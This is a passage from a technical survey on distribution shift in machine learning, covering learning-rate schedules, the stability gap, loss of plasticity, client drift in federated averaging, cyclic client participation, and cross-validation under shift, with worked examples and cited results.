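θ ← θ + γ_k(y − θ)

With γ_k = 1/k, θ is the average of all the labels so far. Suppose the average label is 0 for the first 1,000 examples and 1 afterwards, because the inputs have moved to a different region. The model then needs another 1,000 examples to reach 0.5 and 9,000 to reach 0.9. With a constant step of 0.01, it needs 69 and 230 examples respectively, but its estimate stays noisier. If individual labels have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.07σ, compared with 0.03σ for an average of 1,000 labels.

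The average of all the labels is exactly the pooled fit, so whether the slow response is a fault depends on the target distribution. Decaying the step size can do harm even when the model is well-specified. In the earlier example with snow and antlers, only the second picture gives any information about antlers, and a learner whose step size is almost zero by then will barely learn from it.

### Language models trained in time order

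Developers often train language models with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve until a planned final step. To continue training on newer text, they have to raise the rate again. Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on their 114 monthly snapshots of the web. When the schedule restarted from the same peak every month, the best peak was one-thirtieth of the peak used in the initial training on the first month. Higher peaks made every measure worse. Lower peaks reduced forgetting but also reduced learning from the current month.

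The table gives their results for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 440 billion tokens without replay. As before, the numbers are log-perplexity relative to a model trained on all months together, and lower is better.

| Learning-rate method | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, same peak every month | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Slow decay with the inverse square root of time | −0.007 | 0.067 |
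| No schedule, averaged weights | −0.004 | 0.063 |
| Cosine, with a peak that falls over the months | −0.002 | 0.058 |

Every method that forgot less also learned less from the current month. None of them came close to removing the forgetting, since a loss increase of 0.058 is still about 6% higher perplexity on old text.

Training longer on each month after the first made the forgetting worse. Li and colleagues also ran the same-peak schedule with 220 billion tokens. Both runs used 110 billion tokens for the first month, so the larger run used three times as many tokens for each later month. The score on the current month improved from 0.027 to −0.011, but the score on earlier months worsened from 0.072 to 0.082.

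Li and colleagues tested how well the models predicted names in Wikipedia passages that did or did not change between versions. This partly separates changes in facts, which alter the labelling rule, from changes in topics. On the unchanged passages, the same-peak schedule scored 0.026 for earlier versions and 0.031 for current ones, so it showed no sign of doing worse on older text. They suggest that this test isolates lasting factual knowledge better than general web text, which may also differ between months in things like formatting. A fact that stays true can also appear again in later snapshots, so the model has more chances to learn it.

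Their results on software documentation look more like a change in inputs. The same-peak models improved at predicting the documentation of NumPy, an older programming library, until about 2016, then got worse until 2024. Material about NumPy is most prominent in the early snapshots. On PyTorch, a library released in 2016, the same models did slightly better than the model trained on all the months.

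### The stability gap

Image experiments give a cleaner test, because the domain can change while the classes stay the same. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained a small 18-layer network on clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, one domain after another, with the same 126 classes throughout. Without any protection against forgetting, the network finished training with an average accuracy of 15.1% over the four domains. The lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier domain after learning it averaged 4.9%, compared with 0.8% for random guessing.

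They then mixed stored examples from earlier domains into training and measured accuracy after every update instead of only at the end of each domain. The average lowest accuracy was 9.6% when checked after every update, but 16.5% when checked only between domains. Much of the damage was temporary. They named this pattern the **stability gap**, in which accuracy on old data drops sharply when training on new data begins and then partly or fully recovers.

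Another experiment controlled the size of the shift by rotating the full set of MNIST digits by a further fixed angle in each of three batches. The network could replay 1,000 stored images.

| Rotation per batch | Lowest accuracy on earlier batches |
|---|---|
| 10° | 94.3% |
| 30° | 89.3% |
| 60° | 77.3% |
| 80° | 69.2% |

The lowest accuracy fell by 25 points between the smallest and the largest rotation, while final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points. The labelling rule stayed nearly fixed because De Lange and colleagues kept the total rotation below 180°, at which a six looks like a nine. At 80° per batch, however, a nine in the third batch is only about 20° away from looking like a six in the first, so a few images may have been ambiguous.

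One explanation for the gap is that the old data's gradient is almost zero when the network has just converged, so the first updates depend almost entirely on the new data. Those updates damage what the network had learned from the old data, and it relearns what it lost only afterwards.

This can happen even when the learner keeps all its old data and a perfect solution exists, as in the snow-and-antlers model. After training on the first picture, which has snow but no deer, both weights are 0 and the prediction of 0 is correct. Gradient descent then minimises the summed loss on both pictures, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first picture's gradient is zero at the start, so the first step raises both weights equally, as if the first picture were missing. The prediction for the first picture rises to 0.21 after 12 steps, then returns to 0 as the weights converge to the correct values of (0,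 1). With momentum of 0.9 and the same learning rate, that prediction peaks at 0.41 after 6 steps.

Deep networks behave similarly. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found that accuracy on old data dropped severely even when the loss included all of that data. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy compared optimisers in this setting in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025). In the two benchmarks below, the input distribution changed but the set of labels did not. "Drop" is the largest relative fall in accuracy on old batches, averaged over the batches.

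| Optimiser | Rotated MNIST: drop | Final accuracy | Domain CIFAR-100: drop | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 5.3% | 94.1% | 24.3% | 65.5% |
| SGD with momentum | 11.7% | 95.3% | 23.2% | 67.2% |
| Adam | 9.2% | 95.8% | 25.6% | 69.2% |

On rotated digits, momentum more than doubled the drop, as in the two-weight example. On CIFAR-100 images, the optimisers differed by less than the variation between runs, so momentum cannot be the main cause there. The optimiser that Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues propose had a drop of 5.4% on the digits, which is no better than plain SGD, and 22.4% on CIFAR-100, which is only slightly better.

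The gap doesn't require drift. *Chunking* (2023) split datasets into pieces without any change in distribution, and test accuracy still fell suddenly at the start of new pieces in all but one of its plots. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites another experiment with the same result, in which the network also kept all its old data. The rotation experiment suggests that drift makes the gap larger. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the gap in agents that learn by trial and error, although the tasks changed and not only the inputs.

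A temporary drop matters most if people use the model while it is still learning. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls part of the data stream could cause such drops on purpose.

### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old data, a network can become worse at learning new data. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes this **loss of plasticity** as a gradual decline in the ability to adapt, until the network does much worse than a freshly initialised one. Dohare and colleagues studied it in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

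One proposed cause is dormant units. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, its output and gradient are both zero, so training can't reactivate it. Other explanations include growing weights and the outdated optimiser state described above.

Many of the standard tests change more than the inputs. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) classifies Dohare and colleagues' Continual ImageNet benchmark as input shift, but its classes never repeat, so the network has to learn a new distinction in every batch. Permuting the pixels isolates input shift better, because the digits or objects keep their labels.

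Liu and Mou tested networks on both permuted pixels and random labels. A four-layer network trained on 100 successive permutations of a set of handwritten characters lost about 10% in test accuracy on new permutations. When they gave the MNIST images new random labels in each batch, a similar network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 batches. Test and training accuracy can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that a network loses far less plasticity when the labelling rule stays fixed.

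Sudden change also seems worse than gradual change. Liu and Mou gradually blended the pixels of each permutation into those of the next, which gave some of the highest test accuracies at the hundredth permutation. With random labels, blending the old labels into the new ones in fifty small steps kept accuracy almost perfect, whereas abrupt changes caused a large drop after 20 batches. They argue that a small change in the data moves the best nearby solution only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. They prove this for losses that are smooth and curve upwards around the solution.

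Gradual change can still leave a network with large errors on old data, as the slowly turning inputs did with the linear model.

In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 100 successive pixel permutations of CIFAR-10 and examined what happened inside it. In principle, a network can handle a new permutation by changing only its first layer, so that the later layers receive the same signals as before. Ordinary training did not find this solution and changed the first layer's output much more than necessary.

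They then replaced the sudden switch with a blend of the old and new losses,

(1 − α)J_old + αJ_new

in which α rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of each batch. The old loss came from a single stored mini-batch. This changed the first layer's output less and improved both training and test accuracy, with larger gains in later batches. It also helped with shuffled labels, where the labelling rule does change. Extending the blend over the whole of each batch made accuracy much worse, because the network stayed tied to data that no longer mattered for the test. (Patil and colleagues tested only on the current permutation here, so forgetting did not count against either method.)

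There is less evidence for language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a sequence of tasks and found that later tasks became only mildly harder to fit. The experiment reset the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule at every change of task, which removed two of the possible causes of this difficulty. It was also not designed to imitate a long stream.

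### Do shifted inputs lead to different solutions?

The loss of a deep network can have many separate low regions, or basins. The usual test for whether two networks are in the same basin is whether the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. This matters for any method that averages the weights of several networks, such as federated training.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, conclude that covariate shift alone can lead deep networks to different loss basins. They split MNIST and CIFAR-10 at random into halves with equal numbers of each label. They then trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on each half, with mini-batches of 32 in a matched order. For most pairs of deep networks, the loss rose and accuracy fell significantly along the straight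 line between their trained weights. For networks with one hidden layer, the loss showed no such rise, and accuracy fell by at most about 5%.

The experiment doesn't establish that covariate shift was the cause. Both halves are random samples from the same distribution, so they differ only by chance. Hepburn and colleagues assume a shift between them without measuring it. The result shows that deep networks are sensitive to which examples they receive. Hepburn and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two copies of a network usually ended up in different basins from random differences in mini-batch order and image augmentation alone.

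The copies also trained in parallel, whereas a network on a drifting stream continues from its previous weights. For that case, Hepburn and colleagues cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that a low-loss line did connect the solutions from sequential and simultaneous training.

Larger mini-batches or lower learning rates brought the copies back into the same basin. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to lower noise in SGD, which they scale as γ(N/B − 1) for learning rate γ, N training examples and mini-batches of B. With a learning rate of 0.001 and half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images), the noise scale is 0.78 for mini-batches of 32 and 0.02 for mini-batches of 1,024.

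They also trained two copies on satellite images of the same places, recorded at different light frequencies, so the inputs clearly differed but the landscape labels were identical. There was almost no barrier between the copies, although they had chosen the low learning rate and fairly large mini-batches to favour this outcome. Even so, networks on the line between the two sets of weights scored up to 15% worse on a test set with both kinds of image, and the drop was larger when the frequencies were further apart.

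## What goes wrong in federated training?

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay on the phones or in the hospitals that hold them. Each phone or hospital is a client, and a central server combines what the clients learn. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the approach along with an algorithm called federated averaging (FedAvg), which works in rounds:

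1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client trains the model on its own data, usually for several mini-batch steps.
3. The clients send their new parameters back.
4. The server averages these parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples, and starts the next round.

Because differentiation is linear, a round in which every client makes exactly one gradient step on all its data is identical to one step of gradient descent on the pooled data, however much the clients differ. Taking more local steps per round reduces communication, which is usually the bottleneck. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But after the first step, each client computes its gradients at its own parameters, so the average no longer matches a step on the pooled data.

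Averaging the parameters of deep networks can also produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average was much worse than either network when they started from different random parameters. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg starts all clients from the same parameters in every round.

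### Shift across clients and shift over time

Each client i has its own input distribution P_i(x), even if all clients share the labelling rule P(y|x). This shift is between clients, so it exists even at a single moment. The server can't remove it by shuffling the data, because the data never leave the clients.

The data behind the server's updates can also shift over time. In round r, the server learns from a mixture of the participating clients' distributions,

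P_r(x) = Σ q_i P_i(x), summed over the clients in that round,

where q_i is client i's share of the round's examples. P_r changes if the clients' own data change. It also changes if different clients take part, even when no client's data ever change.

*FedEve* (2025) calls the two effects client drift and period drift, and describes how to produce each separately. To produce only period drift, the experimenter gives clients different data, then reshuffles the selected clients' data evenly among them in every round. To produce only client drift, the experimenter starts with evenly mixed data and divides the selected clients' share unevenly among them.

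### When do local steps change the answer?

For a model with one parameter a and half the squared error as its loss, client i's gradient is h_i(a − a_i*). Here a_i* is the client's own best fit and h_i is the average of x² over its inputs. Each local step of size η multiplies the distance to a_i* by 1 − ηh_i. After K steps, the client has covered a fraction

c_i = 1 − (1 − ηh_i)^K

of the distance. The server's average stops moving when the clients' changes cancel, which happens at

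a = Σ q_i c_i a_i* / Σ q_i c_i

If one model fits all the clients, every a_i* is the same and a equals that shared value, so local steps do no lasting harm, whatever the inputs. If the best fits differ, a depends on K, the number of local steps. With one step, c_i is proportional to h_i and a is the pooled optimum. As K grows, every c_i approaches 1 and a approaches the plain average of the local optima.

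Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the model is y = ax, a line through the origin. Client 1's inputs are uniform over [0, 1] and client 2's over [1, 2], and the two clients have equal weight. The locally optimal value of a is 0.75 for client 1 and 1.607 for client 2. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Local steps per round | Final a | Mean squared error over both ranges | Rounds to cover 99% of the distance to the final a |
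|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.200 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.212 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 0.242 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.332 | 2 |
| Until convergence | 1.18 | 0.338 | 1 |

Pooled training weights client 2 seven times as heavily as client 1 because client 2's larger inputs give its loss seven times the curvature. When both clients train to convergence, the server receives only their optima and weights them equally. Client 1's error falls from 0.20 to 0.07, but client 2's error triples to 0.60.

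Smaller steps reduce the bias but slow training. With a step size of 0.001 and ten local steps per round, the model takes about 350 rounds to reach 1.499. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives a general version of this fixed point and confirms that it is correct with one local step, or if the step size shrinks suitably as the number of local steps grows.

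Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out exactly how bad this trade-off can get for quadratic losses. Suppose every client's curvature lies between μ and L. Let ζ be the root-mean-square size of the client gradients at the pooled optimum, and let χ be an upper limit on how unevenly the combined update treats directions of different curvature. (A lower χ guarantees faster convergence.) The smallest worst-case distance between the final model and the pooled optimum is then

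ζ(L − μχ) / (2μL√χ)

In the two-client example, μ = 1/3, L = 7/3 and ζ = 0.25. Training to convergence makes χ = 1, and the formula then gives 0.32, which is exactly the distance from 1.5 to 1.18, so the example is a worst case for these curvatures.

Wang also proves that penalizing movement away from the server's model, as FedProx does, doesn't improve on this trade-off. This penalty leads to the same limit as ordinary local steps. The SCAFFOLD method can avoid the bias because it sends corrections for the differences between clients' gradients.

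Two more problems can arise outside this example. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) shows that when the loss isn't quadratic, noise in the mini-batch gradients biases FedAvg even if all clients have identical data. Finite, noisy data also give each client a slightly different best fit, even if the same true rule holds for all of them.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, studied a linear model in which clients share the labelling rule, but each has its own input distribution and only a few noisy examples. The clients' gradients can differ arbitrarily at the true parameters, but the differences come from label noise, so they average out as the number of clients grows. In that limit, FedAvg converges to the true parameters, and with a small enough step size, more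 local steps make it converge faster.

They therefore propose measuring how far the average model moves when all clients start from the global optimum and train locally. It moves from 1.5 towards 1.18 in the y = x² example and doesn't move in their linear model. They found this drift close to zero on many realistic federated datasets, which may explain why SCAFFOLD often does no better than FedAvg in practice.

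### How much does shift across clients hurt deep networks?

Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, compared FedAvg under different kinds of shift. He divided the clients into groups and tested each client on its own kind of data. The last column shows the accuracy of a separate model for each group, trained with knowledge of which clients belong to it.

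| What differs between groups | Dataset | Groups | FedAvg | One model per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: different kinds of animal and vehicle | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Inputs: rotation | Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Which classes appear | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 32.5% | 92.7% |
| Labelling rule | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 40.8% | 79.5% |

FedAvg lost 4 and 11 points under covariate shift, compared with 39 under a changed labelling rule and 60 with different classes. This comparison is rough because the rows use different tasks. The separate models also have an easier task in the third row, since each only has to distinguish the classes in its own group.

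Input changes alone can severely degrade a federated model. In *Federated-Continual Dynamic Segmentation of Histopathology guided by Barlow Continuity*, Babendererde, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline tumours in tissue images. They brightened or blurred the images of three of five clients on one dataset and two of four on another, without changing the labelled outlines. They tested on unaltered images using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. In the case where their remedy helped most, the score was 15.8% with plain FedAvg and 71.6% with the remedy.

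The remedy ignores a client's update if the update changes the model's predictions on a public reference dataset too sharply. This is appropriate when the test set contains only unaltered images. If the target distribution included the blurred images, ignoring the clients that have them could make the model worse.

### Shared normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation adds another problem. Suppose a signal inside the network has mean 0 on client A and mean 4 on client B, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. During local training, each client centres the signal on its own mean. The server then averages the running statistics and gets a variance of 1 and a mean of 2, which matches neither client.

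The mean is right for the pooled data, but the variance should be 5. Averaging the two variances leaves out the difference between the clients' means. At prediction time, a typical input from A comes out at −2 and one from B at +2, so a ReLU unit that was active for about half of A's inputs in local training is active for only 2% of them.

*CovFedAvg* (Lucchetti and Völp, 2026) describes FedBN, which avoids this by leaving the normalisation parameters and statistics on each client and averaging everything else. A new client then needs its own statistics before it can use the model. The same raw signal also produces different results on different clients, so a value of 4 becomes +4 on client A and 0 on client B.

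Whether normalising by client is desirable depends on why the inputs differ. A reading of 30 is hot in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit, so if clients use different scales, normalising by client removes a difference in units that has nothing to do with the weather. But if both clients use Celsius and one is in a warmer place, 30 means the same for both, and normalising by client discards a real difference in temperature.

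Lucchetti and Völp point out that the thermometer case isn't covariate shift. Transforming the inputs can change P(y|x) even when every example keeps its label, because the same reading now corresponds to a different state of the world. Researchers who blur, brighten or rescale images often call the result covariate shift without checking whether P(y|x) has changed. In practice, the distinction matters only when the altered inputs overlap with the original ones.

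FedAvg can also perform quite well when the data come from sensors with natural differences. On batches of gas-sensor recordings, Lucchetti and Völp measured a balanced accuracy of 88.9% for FedAvg and 89.8% for their own method, which searches for low-loss paths between client models. Fine-tuning the shared model with a matched amount of computation reached 91.7%.

### When participation follows the clock

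In practice, a client's availability depends on its data, a possibility that McMahan and colleagues explicitly set aside when they selected clients at random. Phones usually train only while they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, which for most people means at night. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which describes training a model for Google's keyboard, reports that most rounds finished around midnight and almost none around noon. The training and evaluation losses also rose and fell daily. Part of that cycle comes from the changing mix of users, so a rise in the loss need not mean that the model has become worse.

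When clients participate at different times of day, a shift across clients becomes a sequential one. Suppose client 1 in the y = x² example is available only by day and client 2 only by night. If the server makes 100 steps of size 0.1 in each period, the value of a swings between 0.78 and 1.61, and the final model depends on when training stops. If the clients instead alternate after every step, the value of a stays between 1.50 and 1.52.

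In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) analysed such cycles for convex losses. Each day has the same sequence of blocks, and examples within a block are drawn i.i.d. from that block's distribution. They proved that after K days, the worst-case excess loss over the best fixed model is at least proportional to 1/K, however many steps each day contains. If all examples are i.i.d., the excess loss falls as 1/√T over T total steps. The lower bound applies to any method that evaluates the loss and gradient of each example once, when it arrives.

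In the worst case, training alternates between blocks of day examples and blocks of night examples. Night examples reveal the next useful direction only after day examples have revealed the previous one, and vice versa. Each day-night cycle therefore reveals at most two new directions, no matter how many steps the blocks contain.

Google trained one keyboard model with about 1.2 million steps over four or five days. With K = 4 days and T = 1.2 million steps, 1/K is about 270 times 1/√T. Including the constants from the proofs, 1/96 for the lower bound and √2 for the i.i.d. guarantee, reduces the ratio to about two. The ratio still grows without limit as the blocks get longer.

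Eichner and colleagues recommend using a separate model for each block instead of a single model. SGD runs through the blocks as usual, and the server creates each block's model by averaging the parameters that SGD passed through during that block. Together, these models achieve the i.i.d. rate of 1/√T, regardless of the number of blocks. This works because SGD's regret bound holds for examples in any order, and the online-to-batch conversion from an earlier section needs i.i.d. examples only within each block. The server must know which block a user belongs to, and a night model has no guarantee for day users.

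They tested this on 1.6 million tweets, using logistic regression to classify each as positive or negative. They divided the day into six blocks and trained over ten simulated days. The single model's predictions shifted towards whichever sentiment was more common in the current block. The block models did at least as well as a model trained on shuffled data.

This doesn't show how well the method works under covariate shift. To make the blocks differ, they discarded tweets by label, so that two thirds were positive around midnight and one third around noon. This is label shift, so a separate midnight model can do better by predicting positive labels more often. If only the inputs changed and the model were well-specified, separate models would have no such advantage.

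Cyclic participation can even speed up convergence. *On the Convergence of Federated Averaging with Cyclic Client Participation* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of clients that become available in a fixed order, with one round per group. With random selection, the error falls as 1/T, where T is now the number of rounds, because the clients sampled in each round only approximate the full set. With a cycle, the error can fall as roughly 1/T², but only if the clients within a group are alike or every client in the group takes part. The faster rate also requires each client to take either a single full gradient step or several local steps that go through its data once in shuffled order. If clients draw their mini-batches independently at random instead, the rate stays at 1/T.

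This result is compatible with Eichner and colleagues' lower bound. The part of the error that comes from differences between groups shrinks as 1/T², where T is the number of cycles, as in their bound for smooth losses. This rate requires many complete cycles and steps small enough that one cycle approximates a single step of pooled gradient descent. A server that trains for four days completes only four daily cycles, far fewer than the rate requires.

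In experiments on clothing images with 100 clients, cyclic participation raised test accuracy by about 5–10% when the clients' data differed strongly. Accuracy also oscillated when the number of groups was largest and clients took several local steps. The clients differed in their mix of classes, so this too was label shift. *Federated Learning under Periodic Client Participation and Heterogeneous Data* (2024) has since proposed an algorithm with convergence guarantees for cyclic participation and non-convex losses.

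Some clients hardly take part in training. In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) analysed a record of 1,000 phones. Of these, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half the time. They propose selecting available clients with probability inversely proportional to how often they are available, and prove that every client then takes part equally often in the long run.

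But the proof assumes that the total weight of the available clients stays nearly constant, which is false when whole groups come and go together. Suppose 900 phones are available only by day and 100 only by night. Each is available twelve hours a day, so the correction changes nothing. If the server selects ten phones per round around the clock, it selects each night phone nine times as often as each day phone. Even if the server selected phones in the correct proportions over the long run, the rounds would not be in random order.

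### When the clients' own data drift

Client data can also change over time for all clients at once. In *Federated Learning Under Temporal Drift*, Kokkula, David and Baruah (2026) simulated seasons with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. Ten clients, all taking part in every round, first trained on all ten classes for five rounds. They then trained through four seasons of five rounds each, with only three or four classes per season, such as coats, boots and pullovers in winter. Accuracy on a test set of all ten classes reached 74% before the seasons began, then fell to about 28%. Without drift, FedAvg stayed at about 75–80%.

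This is label shift by construction, although they describe it as concept drift. The seasons change which classes appear but not what a coat looks like. The shift is also covariate shift to the extent that a picture determines its class, but for pictures that could be either a shirt or a coat, P(y|x) changes with the season.

The missing classes also explain the size of the fall. A model that predicts only the current season's three classes can get at most 30% on a balanced ten-class test, or 40% with four classes. The measured accuracies during the seasons were 26–36%, which fits these limits well, and in summer the accuracy on every absent class was 0%. If the drift had changed the pictures but kept all ten classes in training, the model wouldn't have had this reason to stop predicting any of them.

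Nor does the experiment show that federated training made the forgetting worse. All the clients had the same season at the same time, and there was no comparison with a central model trained on the same sequence. Storing old examples on each client restored most of the accuracy:

| Stored images per class on each client | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 25 | 74% |
| 50 | 78% |
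| 100 | 80% |

Each client started with about 100 images per class, so the last two rows correspond to keeping half or all of the initial data.

*FlashbackCL* (2026) also found that replay was the most important part of its method, which reduced forgetting over time by up to 68% on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. The method extends an earlier one that uses class counts to estimate what each client's model has learned, but it gradually gives old counts less weight. Class counts can't reveal a covariate shift that leaves the mix of classes unchanged.

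Babendererde and colleagues tested a change over time in the inputs alone, but with a single model instead of several clients. They trained on the original tissue images for 75 passes and then switched to brightened or blurred ones. In the main result in the abstract, the Dice score on original images was 42.5% without their method, which rejects updates that change the predictions too sharply, and 62.8% with it. Again, they judged the model only on images of the original kind, which gives an advantage to a method that prevents learning from new images.

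The most realistic test used 50 weeks of transcribed requests to Amazon's Alexa from 10,000 devices. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, by Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues, divided the requests into ten periods and trained a language model to fill in missing words. Without stored requests, the final model's relative perplexity was almost 10 percentage points worse on the earliest period than on the latest. Storing up to 100 requests per device reduced the gap to slightly above 2 points.

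Storing up to 1,000 requests made the results worse, because old requests then outnumbered new ones on most devices. The best replay methods slightly outperformed a model trained on all the periods at once. The data drifted naturally, so both the topics and the right word for a given gap may have changed.

### Can reweighting make the clients agree?

Client drift arises because each client minimises the loss on its own inputs. Importance weighting can give all clients the same objective. If the clients share P(y|x) and each weights its examples by the ratio of the target input density to its own, every client's expected loss equals the risk under the target distribution. With enough data, the local optima then coincide, even if the model is misspecified, and extra local steps no longer change the solution.

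Reweighting is impossible in the two-client example because client 1 has no inputs above 1. If each client instead has 90% of its inputs in its own range and 10% in the other's, the local optima are 1.125 and 1.594, and training to convergence gives an average of 1.36. For a target with equal shares of both ranges, weights of 5/9 on inputs from a client's own range and 5 on inputs from the other's move both local optima to 1.5, but they reduce each client's effective sample size to 36% of its actual size. Pooled training would need no weights, since the two clients' combined data already matches the target.

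*Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and Pethick, 2023) develops importance weighting for shifts between clients and between one client's training and test data. The density ratios used as weights are harder to estimate than in centralised training because no one can see all the clients' inputs together. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, weighting gives a smaller generalisation error than unweighted training, and it reports better results than existing federated methods when clients' data are very unbalanced. It also offers a variant that needs less communication and keeps the privacy guarantees of unweighted training.

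### When does a client gain from taking part?

A client could also ignore the federation and train alone. Jiang and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients*, analyse this choice for a method that predicts the label at x by averaging the labels of nearby examples. The clients send the sums behind these averages instead of locally trained parameters, so there are no local steps to cause client drift. With unlimited data, the federated prediction approaches

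Σ w_i p_i(x) m_i(x) / Σ w_i p_i(x)

where m_i(x) is client i's average label at x and w_i its weight. Under covariate shift all the m_i are the same function, so the prediction is right for every client, whatever its inputs. A client's own prediction also approaches the right answer if it has data near x. The benefit of federating is then only a reduction in noise, and it fades as the client collects more data. A lasting benefit requires the client's own estimate to be aimed at the wrong target, for example because its labelling rule has changed since it collected its data.

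Federated training can still greatly reduce noise if a client's inputs move to a region where the client has few examples. Suppose a hospital has 4 patients over the age of 80, the whole federation including that hospital has 400, and the labels have a noise variance of 1. The hospital's own average then has an error variance of 0.25, while the federated average has an error variance of 0.0025.

If the labelling rule differs between hospitals, the federated average may also have a bias of δ for this one. Jiang and Vidyashankar give an exact formula for the gain from replacing a share ϑ of the local prediction with the federated one. In this example it becomes

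gain = 0.2475(2ϑ − ϑ²) − ϑ²δ²

Without bias, the hospital does best to switch entirely to the federated prediction. A complete switch still helps when there is bias, as long as δ is below about 0.5, or half the standard deviation of the label noise. If the hospital had 400 of 40,000 patients, the limit on δ would be about 0.05.

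## How can drift be detected and a model tested fairly during training?

A random held-out fold resembles the data the learner already has, so the model's error on it can be very different from its error on the next batch. In the y = x² example, the straight line fitted to the first batch would have an error of about 0.006 on a random fold, but its error on the next batch is 1.34. A larger fold would make the 0.006 estimate more precise without making it a better guide to the next batch.

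Drift affects a well-specified model less. For the earlier quadratic with 1,000 noisy labels, the expected error on new labels is about 0.0100 on the fold and 0.0126 on the next batch. Most of each figure is label noise, which no model can remove.

Cross-validation has the same limit. It splits the data into k folds, trains k times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the held-out losses. If the learner shuffles its past batches before splitting, this average estimates the loss on the mixture of those batches. A random split can also put near-copies on both sides. For example, when a camera trap takes ten pictures of the same deer, some land in the training set and others in the held-out fold, so the held-out loss is lower than it would be on unfamiliar pictures.

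Given inputs from the target distribution, we can weight each held-out loss by the ratio of target to training density, as in the importance-weighted cross-validation that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. But we can't estimate this ratio for the next batch until its inputs arrive.

### Shift that the split itself creates

Folds can differ by chance even if the data are i.i.d. In a small dataset, a random split may put most of the examples from one region of the input space into a single fold, so the model trains on few examples from that region and is then tested on many. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera (2012), in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation*, measured how much this affects comparisons of two classifiers by cross-validation.

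One study compared nine classifiers on 27 two-class datasets, most with fewer than 1,000 examples. As a reference, it averaged the results of 200 standard cross-validations and kept the pairs of classifiers that differed significantly. It then counted how often a single cross-validation experiment led to the same conclusion.

Standard folds have equal class proportions but are otherwise random. Balanced folds are made by putting an example and its nearest neighbours of the same class each in a different fold, and maximally shifted folds by putting them all in the same fold.

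| Experiment | Standard folds | Balanced folds | Maximally shifted folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 folds, repeated 5 times | 31.5% | 52.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 folds, repeated twice | 39.8% | 55.7% | 0% |
| 10 folds, once | 45.3% | 49.9% | 1.8% |

These percentages are low partly because the criterion was strict. A single experiment had to reach the same level of significance as the average of 200, so one that fell short may have found only weaker evidence, not the opposite result. Balancing also helped much less with ten folds than with two. Sáez and Romero-Béjar (2022), in *Impact of Regressand Stratification in Dataset Shift Caused by Cross-Validation*, studied the same problem in regression, where there are no classes to keep in proportion.

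Balanced folds are a good idea if future data will resemble past data. On a drifting stream, they remove the difference between training and test inputs that will exist when the model is used. The resulting performance estimate is steadier, but it doesn't measure how well the model will perform on drifted inputs.

### Correcting for fragmented data

Shift between dataset fragments from different times or places can also bias cross-validation, according to *Mitigating covariate shift in non-colocated data with learned parameter priors* (2024). Its remedy changes the training, using an approximation based on Fisher information. In experiments on over 40 datasets, accuracy was more than 5% better than with earlier methods for batches and more than 10% better than with those for folds.

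*Fisher Information for Robust Federated Cross-Validation* (Khan and Syed, 2025) presents a similar method, FIRE, for data split across batches, folds or federated clients. FIRE uses a Fisher-based penalty, examined in a later section, to align training on each fragment with a fixed validation set that represents the target distribution.

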